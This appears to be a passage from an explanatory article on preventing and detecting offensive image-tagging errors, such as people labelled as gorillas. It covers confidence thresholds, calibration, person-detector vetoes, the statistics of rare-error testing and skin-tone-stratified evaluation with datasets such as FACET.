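The tagger must therefore apply "gorilla" only when the estimated probability of a gorilla is above 99.99%. For "goat", 50% is enough if a wrong tag is no worse than a missing one. Under the same formula, Google's block on "gorilla" is the right choice if a wrong tag is infinitely bad.

Google adopted a stricter threshold for "gun" after AlgorithmWatch's test with the thermometer. Kayser-Bril reports in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* that Google's Cloud Vision service stopped giving the picture that label within three days. Google said it had "adjusted the confidence scores" for firearms, but didn't publish how many errors this prevented or how many real guns the service now misses.

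Thresholds work better on some networks than on others. When Goyal and colleagues raised the threshold for faces, the networks trained without labels soon stopped making harmful predictions. Those trained on labels or hashtags needed a higher threshold because they assigned higher confidence to their mistakes. Raising the threshold also removed correct labels such as "people".

### Can the software trust its own 99.99%?

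The rule for "gorilla" depends on calibration. A tagger is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 99% of the photos it scores at 99% for a label show what the label names. Softmax scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated.

Suppose a tagger gives 10,000 photos a score above 99.99% for "gorilla", but only 99% of them show gorillas. Showing the tag would put it on 100 photos of people. By the developer's weights, that is as bad as a million missing tags. Hiding the tag on all 10,000 photos would leave only 9,900 photos of gorillas untagged.

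A tagger calibrated on a test set can be miscalibrated on family albums, because gorillas are much rarer there. If they are 5,000 times rarer relative to people, and the photos are otherwise alike, the odds that a high-scoring photo shows a gorilla fall by the same factor. A score of 99.99% means odds of 9,999 to 1 in the test set but only about 2 to 1 in the albums, so about a third of the gorilla tags at that score would be on people.

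A classifier can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for photos taken in dim light. If 100,000 high-scoring photos contain ten mistakes, the overall error rate is the expected one in 10,000. If all ten mistakes are among 1,000 dim photos, the error rate for those photos is one in 100.

### A vaguer label, or none

When a tagger gives two labels similar scores, it can use a broader label that covers both. If a photo scores 45% for "gorilla" and 40% for "chimpanzee", the tagger can apply "ape" with fairly high confidence. This works well for zoo photos but badly for photos of people, because "ape" is just as offensive as "gorilla". Facebook's prompt used the broad label "Primates", and Flickr tagged William's portrait with "animal".

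People are mammals, but Kayser-Bril noted that Google seemed to apply the label "mammal" only to other animals. If a photo might show a person, a safe fallback has to avoid all animal labels, including broad ones like "mammal", and either describe something else, such as "outdoors", or show nothing.

Withholding labels makes the software less useful, and Goyal and colleagues point out that a classifier that always withholds them is useless. They mention sending doubtful pictures to a human annotator as one alternative. This is hard to do while keeping photo libraries private, and Flickr had promised its users that no human would look at their pictures.

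Some newer models rarely decline to answer. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested vision-language models on real faces with questions about hiring, law and healthcare, including some that nobody could answer from a face. The weakest model answered 99% of the unanswerable questions. The abstract doesn't mention animal labels, but a model that answers such questions probably needs explicit training before it will withhold a doubtful label.

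### A person detector with a veto

A developer can run a separate person detector on every photo and hide the "gorilla" label whenever it finds someone. This is one way to keep Zunger's promise to be more careful about words in photos of people. Users then see a person tagged as a gorilla only if the tagger and the detector both fail.

Suppose the tagger puts "gorilla" on one in 10,000 photos of people, whatever their skin colour, and the detector misses 1% of people in one group and 5% in another. Without the veto, 100 in a million photos of each group would get the wrong tag. With the veto, if the two failures are independent, the rate falls to one in a million for the first group (1/10,000 × 1/100) and five in a million for the second. Both groups get far fewer wrong tags, but the second group now gets them at five times the rate of the first.

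The gap in real detectors may be smaller. Gustafson and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a common design, and counted a person as found if the detector drew a box that roughly matched their own box for that person. It missed 1.6% of people with the lightest skin tone and 3.5% of those with the darkest. They counted every box it drew, including low-scoring ones, so a product that ignored those would miss more people.

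The tagger and the detector probably don't fail independently, because a dim, blurred or partly hidden face is hard for both. Suppose 2% of a group's photos are badly lit, and the tagger makes all its "gorilla" errors on those, at a rate of one in 200. Its overall rate is still one in 10,000. If the detector misses 5% of the group overall but 80% of the people in the badly lit photos, 80 wrong tags per million photos get past the veto, instead of the five expected if the failures were independent. In Alciné's album, where one cause seems to have produced some 80 errors, a detector with the same weakness might have let most of them through.

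A detector that relies on bodies and clothes should share fewer weaknesses with the tagger than one that relies on faces. The tagger's own "people" label is a poor substitute for a separate detector. In Meta's tests, the network trained on labelled ImageNet pictures applied "face" or "people" to only 18% of lighter-skinned men. Even the best network applied them to 57% of darker-skinned men, so a veto based on those labels would have missed the other 43%.

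Still, vetoing animal labels whenever the software also detects a human would have prevented some known errors. In AlgorithmWatch's cartoon test, Apple's and Google's software both detected something human (Google's labels included "Human Body") but evidently didn't use that to suppress the animal label.

The veto's main drawback is that people and animals often appear together. Goyal and colleagues didn't count "dog" or "cat" as errors in everyday scenes, since many people in them were holding pets. A veto on "dog" would have to hide the label only if the supposed dog is in the same place as the person. For "gorilla", it's enough to hide the label whenever a person is detected anywhere in the photo, because this would wrongly hide it only in zoo photos with visitors in them and photos where the detector mistakes a gorilla for a person.

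### Why a clean test proves little

If a classifier makes an error at a rate of *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent pictures is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. A tester who finds no errors in 3,000 pictures can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000.

A tagger with an error rate of one in 10 million would pass that test 99.97% of the time but still mislabel 100 people in a billion photos. To show that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million, a tester would need about 30 million pictures without an error, and another 30 million for each group. Checking the 99.99% threshold for "gorilla" would take about 30,000 high-scoring photos without a mistake, and few companies have that many pictures of gorillas.

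The test sets in this field are much smaller. FACET has about 1,000 people with the darkest skin tone, so even if a classifier made no errors on them, its true error rate for that group could still be 0.3%. The set that Meta used for its animal labels has 62 pictures of people over 70. The smaller Instagram network gave a non-human label to two of them (3.2%), and the larger network to none. With no errors in 62 pictures, the larger network's true rate could still be nearly 5%, so it may not be an improvement.

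These calculations also assume that the pictures are independent. Meta's set includes up to two pictures of each person, and a classifier is likely to get both right or both wrong, so the set's 2,982 pictures provide less evidence than 2,982 independent pictures would.

### Looking where errors are likely

Testers can find rare errors with far fewer pictures if they choose difficult ones. Suppose the overall error rate is one in 10 million, but all the errors occur in photos of a dark-skinned person in dim light with a partly hidden face, which make up one photo in 10,000. The error rate among those photos is one in 1,000, and a test on 3,000 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

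To choose such pictures, testers need to know who is in them. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, note that most image collections don't record people's race, gender or age, and that most existing labels are annotators' guesses. FACET's team hired trained annotators in six countries to label 50,000 people in 32,000 pictures. Three annotators judged each person's skin tone, each choosing at least two neighbouring shades on the ten-shade Monk scale. Annotators also recorded the lighting on each person, because it changes how dark the skin looks.

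Many earlier tests used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types and was designed to predict sunburn. It distinguishes poorly between darker tones, and researchers often merge its types into "lighter" and "darker". Merging can hide a higher error rate for people with the darkest skin. In the FACET results, the person detector missed between 1.6% and 2.0% of people at each of the eight lightest Monk shades, then 2.7% at the ninth and 3.5% at the tenth. If the researchers had merged the shades into two halves, the miss rates would have been about 1.8% and 1.9%.

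Combining characteristics can narrow the problem further. Among bald people, the detector missed 1.0% of those with the three lightest skin shades and 3.3% of those with the three darkest. Among people with straight, wavy, curly or coily hair, it found darker-skinned people slightly more often.

Khazaie and colleagues warn against reporting only the difference between groups. In the veto example, error rates of one and five per million differ by just 0.0004 percentage points, although one group gets five times as many insults. The difference can also be small because a model performs equally badly for every group, so a useful report gives each group's error rate as well as the difference.

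Testers can also change one thing about a picture and see whether the labels change, as AlgorithmWatch did with skin colour. Katzman and colleagues call this a perturbation-based approach and mention researchers who retook photos with wigs and other props. A developer can darken, blur or rotate thousands of portraits automatically. But real dim light also adds noise and hides detail, so it's better to include some pairs of pictures of the same person taken in bright and dim light. Meta's face dataset has one bright and one dark video of each person where possible.

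The test should include the worst labels even if the product will block them. Agarwal and colleagues found that labels below the top one can also reveal bias. If testers record how close the score for "gorilla" came to the top score for each face, they can spot a group at risk from a few thousand pictures without waiting for an error. But Katzman and colleagues think it is probably impossible to list every harmful pairing of image and label in advance. For example, few testers would have thought to check whether photos of Dachau were labeled "jungle gym".

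Outside testers can look for combinations the company missed. Google responded to AlgorithmWatch's thermometer picture within days, but a few pictures aren't enough to establish whom an error affects. Google said it had found the same mistake across a range of skin tones, with "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Agathe Balayn, a doctoral student at Delft who tried several pictures herself, also thought the service might be inaccurate without being biased. Outsiders could more easily establish whether a service is biased if companies gave them the raw scores, including those for blocked labels.

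Raji told AlgorithmWatch in 2020 that outside pressure was still the main way engineers learned of these failures, and that many people had usually suffered by the time someone complained. Testing by a company's own staff can find errors earlier, as it did with the Nest camera's error, which was caught before any customer saw it, according to The New York Times' unnamed source. But no internal test covers a billion photos, so an app also needs an easy way to report a bad label, which Damien couldn't find in Apple Photos. Because errors cluster, one report can lead engineers to many similar pictures whose owners never complained.
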